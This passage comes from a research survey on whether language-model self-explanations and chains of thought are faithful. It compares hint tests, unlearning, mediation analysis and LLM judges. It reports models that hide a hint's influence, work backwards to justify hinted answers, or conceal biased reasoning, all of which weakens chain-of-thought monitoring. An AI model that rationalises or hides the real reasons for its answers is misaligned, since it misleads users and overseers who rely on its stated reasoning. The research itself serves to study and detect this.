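Many users can only send a model questions and read its replies. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) presents a check designed for this situation and calls what it measures faithfulness. The check is limited to explanations that make a testable claim. In one example, Llama 2 70B rejects a candidate for a senior software job. The evaluator asks for a minimal edit to the CV that would make the model answer yes, and the model changes a biology degree to one in computer science. The evaluator then submits the edited CV in a new session, so the earlier conversation can't influence the answer. The explanation passes because the model now says yes.

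Madsen and colleagues also ask the model to list or redact the words it needs. If the explanation is right, the model should answer "unknown" once those words are removed. Results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For Llama 2 70B, the edits passed the test only on film reviews, while lists of important words passed only on two of the other tasks. They conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general.

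Madsen and colleagues' check avoids part of Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, because the explanation is itself a prediction about the model's behaviour. If the explanation is that an edit would change the answer, and the edit does change it, the prediction is true whatever happened inside the model. But they also infer that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. The model might instead have rejected the candidate for lack of experience, and a computer science degree might have been enough to make up for it.

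The two groups disagree most clearly about models that imitate people. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a model with no knowledge of itself might imitate human decisions and edits well enough for its explanations to be self-consistent "and thus faithful". Parcalabescu and Frank would see consistent outputs without evidence of a shared process. The difference matters more to someone investigating whether the model discriminated against a candidate than to someone who wants to know which CVs it will accept.

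The check is still used to measure faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used it and another metric to choose explanations for prompts, and found that the choices could differ substantially between the two.

### Self-consistency as a goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that self-consistency is worth pursuing for its own sake. Developers usually train a model on one input at a time, but some failures show up only across several inputs, such as changing an answer to suit the user's opinion. They propose a function $\phi$ that is 0 when two responses are consistent and −1 when they aren't. Training can then combine an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}$ with a reward for consistency:

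$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\lambda$ is the weight on consistency. Pres and colleagues treat the faithfulness of a chain of thought as a special case. If missed payments are the stated reason for a loan decision, the evaluator removes them and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies.

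Developers can make a model's behaviour match its descriptions of itself by training it either to produce more accurate descriptions or to behave as described. With the second approach, an explanation that was false when the model produced it could become a good guide to later decisions. Users may find that more useful than an accurate account of the original decision.

But Parcalabescu and Frank's objection becomes more serious once developers train for consistency. Training rewards any process that makes the outputs agree, including one that writes explanations separately from decisions, so a high score on the same test would then be weaker evidence about the internal process. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also avoid contradictions by giving unhelpfully cautious answers, and they cite a 2026 experiment in which consistency training amplified sycophancy. They therefore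 want to combine consistency training with objectives that reward helpfulness, and they don't aim for perfect consistency.

### Unlearning a step of the reasoning

Another response is to intervene inside the model. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes contextual from parametric faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness, which corruption tests are meant to measure, is the model's reliance on the written reasoning. Parametric faithfulness is whether that reasoning matches what the model draws on in its parameters to reach the answer. Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the same information in the parameters, so the model may be able to reconstruct the sentence.

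Their test splits a chain of thought into sentences and makes the model unlearn each one separately. Further training lowers the probability of the sentence's content words, while an added constraint keeps other behaviour close to the original. The evaluator then asks the question again, this time without any written reasoning. With $y$ for the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ for the answer after unlearning step $i$, the chain counts as faithful if

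$$y^{(i)} \neq y \quad \text{for at least one step } i.$$

Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without its reasoning. Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the reasoning chains, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed a larger share of answers than adding a mistake to the text did.

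Unlearning might also damage the model, so they checked its answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, between 95% and 99.5% stayed the same, and general exam scores barely changed. But even slight damage matters, because a chain has about five steps and passes if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. For LLaMA-3-8B on StrategyQA, unlearning a step changed 4.3% of the other answers. If each step independently had that chance of changing the original answer, about 20% of chains would pass by accident, while 31% actually passed. On ARC-Challenge, the same calculation gives 8%, while 40% passed. These estimates are rough, partly because some of the other questions may have needed the unlearned fact, but they suggest that the evidence is much stronger on some datasets than on others.

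Tutek and colleagues describe their score as a lower bound. An unchanged answer may mean that the explanation was unfaithful, but it may also mean that the unlearning failed or that the model could reach the answer another way. They found that chains passed more often where unlearning was more effective, with a correlation of 0.935, and take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. However, stronger unlearning also damages the model more, which could produce part of the correlation.

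The test measures whether the verdict depends on stored knowledge, not whether the model used the text it wrote. In the fact-checking example about the riots, suppose that unlearning "Los Angeles County is the most populous county" changes the verdict. The same sentence copied from an encyclopedia would also have passed, because the test uses the reasoning only as material to unlearn. Comparing a model's own steps with relevant steps from another source would show whether its own do any better on the test.

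The test also excludes questions where writing out the reasoning changes the answer, and the text often matters most on those questions. When Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to reasoning that didn't mention a hint, this restriction left only cases where the model already gave the hinted answer without writing out any reasoning. Tutek and colleagues also avoided arithmetic, because facts are easier to unlearn than methods of calculation.

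### Models edited to have known reasons

To find out how often a test mistakes an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one, researchers need cases where they know the model's reason for its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tried to create such cases by editing what a model knows. An unedited model should answer two when asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. A model edited to treat a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture should also answer two, but for a different reason. Each model is paired with one explanation that fits it and one that fits the other model.

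A good metric should give the matching explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measure how often it does so. With $Z$ for the set of pairs, $\mathcal{F}$ for the metric, $u$ for the matching explanation and $v$ for the other one,

$$D(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{F}(u) > \mathcal{F}(v)\big].$$

Zaman and Srivastava tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step questions. They used artificial explanations because the models' own often failed to mention the edited facts. The table averages their reported scores over both models, with and without the analogy task, where most of the edits failed according to their own check.

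| Metric | All four tasks | Without analogies |
|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Added mistakes | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Filler tokens | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Early answering | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Simulatability | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inserted words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so even the best metrics were slightly better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations of model and task. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on the questions that require several steps. CC-SHAP leads narrowly in the first column because of Gemma's scores of 0.90 and 0.94 on analogies, where the supposedly known reasons are least certain.

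The scores near zero are misleading because the formula counts ties as failures. The insertion test gives only a pass or a fail, so if neither explanation mentions the inserted word, the two tie. A score of 0.00 therefore means that the matching explanation never got the better result, but every pair may have been a tie. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous metrics are better than pass-or-fail ones at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Continuous scores do carry more information, but counting ties as failures exaggerates the difference.

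A larger problem is that the edits may not determine the model's reasons. In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. They checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. But a statement in the prompt can make a similar sentence more probable without determining the answer. When they edited Qwen's parameters instead, the filler-token metric's best result, 0.82 on fact-checking, fell to 0.46.

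Sun continued this line of work in 2026 with FaithMATE, a framework for examining how reliable existing chain-of-thought metrics are. It studies how contextual and parametric faithfulness interact under optimization. If training a model to do better on one kind of test left its score on the other unchanged, developers could not substitute the easier test for the harder one.

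## Whether leaving out an influence makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava asked language models what the ancient environment had been in an Arizona desert where fossilised wood was found. One model answered "desert". When the prompt included a professor's suggested answer, the model wrote that fossilised wood indicates trees, that deserts typically lack trees and that trees dominate forests, and then answered "forest". Every step is true and supports the answer, but the explanation doesn't mention the professor.

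A hint test counts this text as unfaithful. Researchers disagree about whether it should, because the text omits something that influenced the answer but contains no obvious falsehood about how the model reached it. The distinction between omission and falsehood affects a large part of the evidence, since Zaman and Srivastava report that most claims of unfaithful chains of thought rely on hint tests.

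### The misled reader

The main argument against omissions is that they lead people to trust a model for the wrong reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical model that justifies a recommendation without mentioning that it relied on a spurious correlation. They require a faithful explanation to be complete, so that people can use it to understand or predict the model. The fossil explanation fails this requirement, because someone who had read it would not expect the answer to change if the professor had favoured "glacier".

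Many researchers do depend on chains of thought in this way. The revised version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on the technique. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. This work would be undermined if the chains of thought were unfaithful, but the count doesn't measure how often they have misled anyone.

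Barez and colleagues ask for a chain of thought to include "all the relevant causal aspects" of a conclusion in the 2025 version of their paper, and "all critical causal aspects" in the revision, but not every internal computation. A hint that changes the answer is critical on any ordinary reading. As Zaman and Srivastava note, Barez and colleagues still value chains of thought for communication and monitoring but caution against relying on them alone, as do Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 hint tests supply much of the evidence.

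### What a short text can include

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a post on the forum LessWrong about chain of thought (CoT), argues the opposite. A decision can depend on more factors than anyone could write down, and people leave out many of them when they explain their own decisions, so the post questions why anyone would expect more from a language model. Zaman and Srivastava add that a language model's computation is spread over many components working at once, so a readable sequence of sentences has to compress it. They would call an explanation that leaves out a factor incomplete, and call it unfaithful only if it doesn't match the model's reasoning.

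Barez and colleagues agree that the text compresses the computation, and give this as one cause of unfaithfulness, but they reject the comparison with people. People can check a human expert's account against documents and other evidence, whereas researchers often use chains of thought without doing so. A model can also learn during training to keep its objectives out of the text. These are good reasons to demand more from models than from people, but they don't establish whether a text that falls short is false or just incomplete.

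METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed two standards in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025). Under strict faithfulness, the model must acknowledge that it used a clue. Relaxed faithfulness also accepts a text that contains every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it doesn't mention the clue. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23, it meets the relaxed standard. The relaxed standard therefore allows false statements as well as omissions, because the sum came from the clue and not from a dream.

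METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out some reasoning, and found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. The usual hints, including the professor's opinion, were so simple that the models could identify the suggested answer without writing anything. If a model doesn't mention such a hint, that is therefore weak evidence that it would also leave out reasoning it needed to write down. But METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

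### Silence and denial

Zaman and Srivastava tried three hints: a professor's opinion, tags containing the answer, and black squares marking it. The table gives two models' results on OpenBookQA for the hint test. For the texts that failed, it also gives results for the filler test, which replaces the text with dots.

| Model and hint | Cases where the model followed the hint | Failed the hint test | Of these, answer changed without the text |
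|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, professor | 292 | 80% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tags | 488 | 99% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, black squares | 27 | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 32B, professor | 84 | 65% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 32B, tags | 156 | 94% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B, black squares | 65 | 100% | 72% |

The answer often depended on a text that failed the hint test, but how often varied widely. For Llama 3.3 70B with the tags, the answer changed in only 1 of 471 cases. Results on the unlearning test varied just as much. Llama 3.2 3B was the only model for which at least half of the testable texts passed, and none of Gemma's 83 passed on StrategyQA with the professor hint. These results support Zaman and Srivastava's narrower claim that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a text unfaithful, but they don't show that most such texts matter to the answer.

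Some of the texts that failed may make a false claim as well as omit the hint's influence. The language model that judged them was supposed to pass a text only if it clearly stated that the hint influenced the answer. Under its instructions, a text fails if it mentions the professor but claims the model would have chosen the same answer anyway. That claim is false if the professor did change the answer. The hint test therefore gives the same score to a text that leaves out the hint's influence and a text that denies it. On OpenBookQA, all of Qwen's texts under the professor hint contained words related to the hint, yet 65% of them failed. To separate omissions from falsehoods, researchers would need to sort these texts by what they claim about the professor.

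The judge was also unreliable on individual texts. Zaman and Srivastava labelled 100 texts by hand and agreed with it on 80. It identified only 31% of the texts that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged did so. These figures imply that the judge found 14 acknowledgements and Zaman and Srivastava found 16, so its overall rate was about right even though it often flagged the wrong texts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts without any hint-related words, and the overall pattern held.

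### Disclosure in one of several samples

If a model leaves out a hint only because a short text can't include everything, it might mention the hint when it answers the same question again. Zaman and Srivastava test this with a measure called faithful@k. They sample 128 answers to each question and keep the $n$ that follow the hint. If $c$ of these disclose it, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen texts does so is

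$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which they average over questions. Suppose 32 answers follow the hint and 4 of them disclose it. A single text then has a 12.5% chance of disclosing the hint, but faithful@16 is 95%.

With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference with the tags or the black squares. Among the larger models, Qwen 3 32B improved with all three hints, though less with the tags and squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but that can't be a general rule, since Young found that models disclosed a professor's opinion less often than tags.

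Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which they attribute partly to tight limits on length. But faithful@k draws more texts without making any of them longer, so it doesn't test the effect of length. Chen and colleagues had also found that texts omitting the hint were longer on average.

They also consider the possibility that the measure selects rare favourable texts. They argue against it because chance disclosure should produce similar growth for every hint, perhaps from different starting rates. But different starting rates are enough to produce very different curves. Gemma disclosed the professor hint in about 18% of the single-answer tests and the tags in about 0.5%. If each text independently had these chances, the probability of at least one disclosure in 16 would be

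$$1 - 0.82^{16} \approx 0.96 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.995^{16} \approx 0.08.$$

The steep and flat curves are therefore what chance would produce.

Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. It wrongly credited 11% of the hand-labelled texts that didn't acknowledge the hint. If it made such errors independently at that rate, it would wrongly credit at least one of 16 such texts about 84% of the time. The near-zero results for some hints show that its errors weren't spread so evenly, but errors could still explain part of the high score under the professor hint.

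Even with a perfect judge, faithful@k wouldn't address the argument about misled readers. It is adapted from pass@k, which estimates how often at least one of $k$ generated programs works. Programmers can run the programs and keep one that passes, but someone who has one explanation gains nothing from a disclosure in another that they never see. An overseer who can repeat the prompt and read all 16 explanations might benefit, so faithful@k is more useful for measuring what repeated sampling can reveal than for judging whether a particular explanation is faithful.

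### Influence that passes through the text

Zaman and Srivastava also ask whether a text that doesn't mention the hint can carry its influence. They use causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes:

$$\text{hint} \to \text{written reasoning} \to \text{answer}, \qquad \text{hint} \to \text{answer}.$$

Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning that follows from it. With $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

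$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big].$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out and inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on every dataset. The direct effect was generally larger with the tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. Qwen 3 32B was an exception. With the tags, its indirect effect was negative, which means the reasoning written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely, so it can't have led the model to that answer.

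Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a similar effect with a different procedure. They collected 40 texts in which a reasoning model followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They cut each text off after every sentence, pasted the beginning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers. The hinted answer usually became gradually more likely as they included more sentences. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions about what to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the procedure to medical questions.

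These experiments show that the text can influence the answer, but they don't measure how much it influenced the answer when the hint was present. The following probabilities of the hinted answer are invented to illustrate this.

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| With the hint | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The indirect effect is 0.50, yet once the hint is in the prompt, the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. The model could have chosen the answer because of the hint and then written an argument persuasive enough to lead to that answer without the hint. The filler test is a useful check because it keeps the hint in the prompt. With the tags on OpenBookQA, removing the reasoning changed Gemma's answer in only 8% of the cases the test covered.

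Even when the influence passes through the text, the text may not reveal it. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen 3 8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the names on otherwise identical résumés. Such models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning, but the names changed the reasoning in ways that help explain the biased decisions. Sentences that described a candidate as overqualified made rejection more likely. If a candidate's name made the model more likely to write such a sentence, a reader would see the step that led to the rejection but not that the name had contributed.

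Jia and colleagues would count an influence as faithful if it passes entirely through the text. Barez and colleagues use a separate term, "causal", for a chain of thought whose steps affect the answer but may leave out other important factors. Zaman and Srivastava would often call the same text faithful but incomplete, so the two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to call it faithful.

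### A derivation that is false on either view

Barez and colleagues also distinguish omissions from falsehoods in their revision. They describe texts that rationalise a hinted answer as "actively misleading", and texts that leave out an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false". Their example of a shortcut, taken from Lindsey and colleagues, is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model combined calculation with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one. If the model didn't also carry a digit internally, that description was false rather than incomplete, and Barez and colleagues put the example in the wrong category.

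In a clearer case from the same work, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8 and led to 4. Tracing its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would produce the hinted answer. Barez and colleagues count this as misleading because the text presents a process the model didn't use. Zaman and Srivastava should also count it as false, since they define faithfulness as agreement between the text and the computation behind the decision.

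Their tests could still give the derivation a good score, because replacing it with dots might change the answer, and pasting it into a prompt without the hint would probably make 4 more likely. In the fossil example, suppose tracing showed that the model used the link between fossilised wood and forests, but chose "forest" over "desert" only because of the professor. Zaman and Srivastava could call the explanation faithful but incomplete, while Barez and colleagues would call it unfaithful because it leaves out a critical cause.

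## How far the verdict depends on the measure

Researchers studying the same explanation of the same model can reach different verdicts because they chose different measures. Several groups have examined how much this choice matters by applying different measures to the same models and explanations.

Disagreement among measures is separate from disagreement among explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often explained the same prediction differently. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. The 2026 paper also notes that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities, as gradients and Shapley values do. Krishna and colleagues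 concluded that practitioners need principled measures for comparing explanations, but such measures can resolve the disagreement only if they agree with each other.

### Opposite rankings of the same images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained one network to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. They used four attribution methods to explain its outputs on 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network.

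They evaluated all five kinds of map with two deletion curves and a correlation between each pixel's attribution and the drop in the score when only that pixel changes. For one curve, they removed the most relevant pixels first, as usual. For the other, they removed the least relevant first, so the score should stay high if the map is good.

The two deletion curves gave roughly opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the best method was either SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on what replaced the removed pixels. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, SHAP came third and the gradient multiplied by the input came last. Edge detection was among the best two on this supposed measure of faithfulness, even though its maps contain no information about the network.

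Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. Edge detection gives low scores to large blocks of even colour, and replacing those blocks with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input give negative scores to pixels that count against the output, so those pixels come before the irrelevant ones in the least-relevant-first curve. Both methods did worse than a random order on this curve, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was least confident.

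They also checked whether the images whose maps scored high on one measure scored high on another, using Spearman's rank correlation.

| Measures compared | Gradient size | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel correlation and most relevant first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least relevant first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
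| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most relevant first, with random colours and with the average colour | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A high score is good on the most-relevant-first curve and bad on the least-relevant-first curve. The positive correlation in the third row therefore means that the images where SHAP's maps looked best on one curve were usually the images where they looked worst on the other, unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention doing. A likely cause is that the network's score falls easily on some images whichever pixels are removed first, which raises the maps' scores on both curves.

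Finally, they tested whether each measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between these rankings, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The agreement score is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without edge detection.

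Tomsett and colleagues conclude that an average score is a poor guide to which method will be most faithful on a new image. But alpha could be low even if the measure is accurate. If methods are more faithful on some inputs than on others, as Jacovi and Goldberg thought possible, an accurate measure would also rank them differently from image to image. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes making the rankings more consistent by changing how the network is trained, but the new rankings would apply to a different network.

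### Choosing between measures for text

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found a similar conflict for a single sentence from a film review. They compared four attributions, including LIME's and one that deletes each word in turn. By sufficiency, LIME was the worst of the four and word deletion the best. The two swapped places when they measured what share of the words they had to remove, most important first, before the prediction changed. The two measures ordered five of the six pairs of methods differently.

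To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues introduced the pairwise test that Zaman and Srivastava later adapted to explanations in ordinary language. In the original version, each pair consists of an attribution from a real method and random scores for the same text. A measure's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it rates the real attribution as more faithful. Chan and colleagues tested six measures on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT (an early language model from Google) and a smaller convolutional network.

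| Measure | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Correlation of importance with the probability as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Correlation of importance with the drop from removing single words | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% |

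The last measure does badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so most pairs tie, and ties count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take less compute. Each needs at most five runs of the model per text, while the two correlations need an average of 87.

However, diagnosticity does not show whether two measures agree. On BERT, comprehensiveness fails on 23.3% of pairs and sufficiency on 26.4%, so they could disagree on almost half of all pairs if they never fail on the same one. People also usually need a measure to choose between two real attributions, which is much harder than telling a real attribution from random scores.

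Diagnosticity also depends on the experiment. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports averages of only 0.39 for a normalised version of comprehensiveness and 0.35 for sufficiency. New versions that account for the size of the attributions reached 0.53 and 0.46. The measures in that study also ranked the attribution methods differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) report that measures give conflicting results for classifiers of tabular data too, leaving users unsure which explanation is most faithful.

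### Comparing scores between models

A single measure can also mislead when researchers use it to compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models that have four inputs, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

With all four inputs present, both models output 1. Each coefficient is what its input contributes, so the correct attributions are known. If you delete the inputs of $f_1$ from most to least important, the total drop after each deletion is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both attributions are correct, but the one for $f_2$ scores higher because one input contributes most of that model's output.

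Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest averages that any order of deletion could produce for the same model and input. The normalised score is the position between these limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

Both linear models now score 1. For real models, the limits varied widely. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

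They then applied eight attribution methods to twelve language models and compared the rankings before and after normalising. For comprehensiveness on news articles, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for attribution methods. They describe this pattern as consistent across all five datasets, but for sufficiency on a dataset of sentence pairs, the ranking of models did not change at all, while the ranking of methods had a $\tau$ of 0.86.

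Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading publications that compared unnormalised scores between models. Some claimed that a training method or model design made explanations more faithful, when it might only have made the model rely on fewer words. This problem affects comparisons of attribution methods on a single model much less.

Normalising exaggerates differences when the limits are close together. For the film classifier, every order of deletion gives an average drop of either 0.3 or 0.375, and normalising turns these into 0 and 1. A reader who saw only the normalised scores would think the orders were as different as possible. Reporting the limits along with the score is safer.

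Similar choices arise for graph neural networks, which process data such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Shanklin and colleagues report that Azzolin and colleagues (2025) described faithfulness measures for these networks using a set of adjustable parameters and recommended choosing them to suit the task. Azzolin and colleagues also questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for these networks.

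### Three judges of the same reasoning

Tests of self-explanations also disagree, as Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison showed. The two tests that Dhaini and colleagues used gave opposite verdicts on 48% of explanations for a set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models. Even a single hint test can produce widely varying results, because someone has to decide whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

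Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of making this decision. He applied all three to the same 10,276 cases from his earlier study, in which 12 open-weight models had switched to the hinted answer.

| Judge | How it decides | Share judged to acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Matches any of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
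| Keywords and panel | Uses the same search, then takes a majority vote of three language models where nothing matches | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Decides whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The keyword figure is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies a rate of about 82% rather than 74.4%. The totals for the other two judges match their breakdowns, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

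Young attributes the gap to what each judge counts as an acknowledgement. A keyword search counts any mention of the hint, while Sonnet is supposed to count only mentions that present the hint as a reason. Suppose a model correctly answers Jupiter when asked which planet has the shortest day, but answers Saturn when the prompt includes a professor's opinion that the answer is Saturn.

| What the model writes (invented) | Is the hint mentioned? | Is it given as a reason? |
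|---|---|---|
| "Saturn is a gas giant that turns in under eleven hours, so it must be Saturn." | No | No |
| "The professor suggested Saturn. It is a gas giant that turns in under eleven hours, so it must be Saturn." | Yes | No |
| "The professor suggested Saturn and probably knows better than I do, so it must be Saturn." | Yes | Yes |

The judges disagree about the text in the middle row, and both verdicts are right because the judges are answering different questions. Someone looking for signs that the prompt contained a suggestion would find one in the text. But a reader who wanted to know why the model chose Saturn would come away believing that it did so because of the length of Saturn's day.

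### Kappa and the direction of disagreement

Young measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce given how often each accepts a text. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For hints from a professor, which Young classes as sycophancy, the panel and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of texts. Chance alone would have produced 53.7%, so kappa was only 0.06.

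| Hint | Panel's rate | Sonnet's rate | Texts only the panel accepted | Texts only Sonnet accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Model's earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Tags containing the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Answer the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

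The panel accepted 97.3% of texts and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. With those rates, kappa cannot exceed about 0.064, so the observed kappa of 0.06 does not show that their verdicts are unrelated. The panel accepted nearly every text that Sonnet accepted, as we would expect if Sonnet applied a stricter standard to the same evidence.

The disagreement is harder to explain for hints about the model's earlier answer. Given the two rates, kappa could have been as high as about 0.40, but it was 0.11. The panel rejected 52 of the 231 texts that Sonnet accepted, so a difference in strictness can't be the whole explanation. For hints about the grader, the two rates are only 2.9 points apart, although the judges disagreed on 19% of the texts. The choice of judge therefore has little effect on the overall rate for these hints, but it can change the verdict on whether a particular text acknowledges the hint.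 Young's conclusion that the choice hardly matters here is true only of the overall rate.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth with the panel to third with Sonnet, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash came last with both. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to show how stable such rankings are.

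### Limits of the judge comparison

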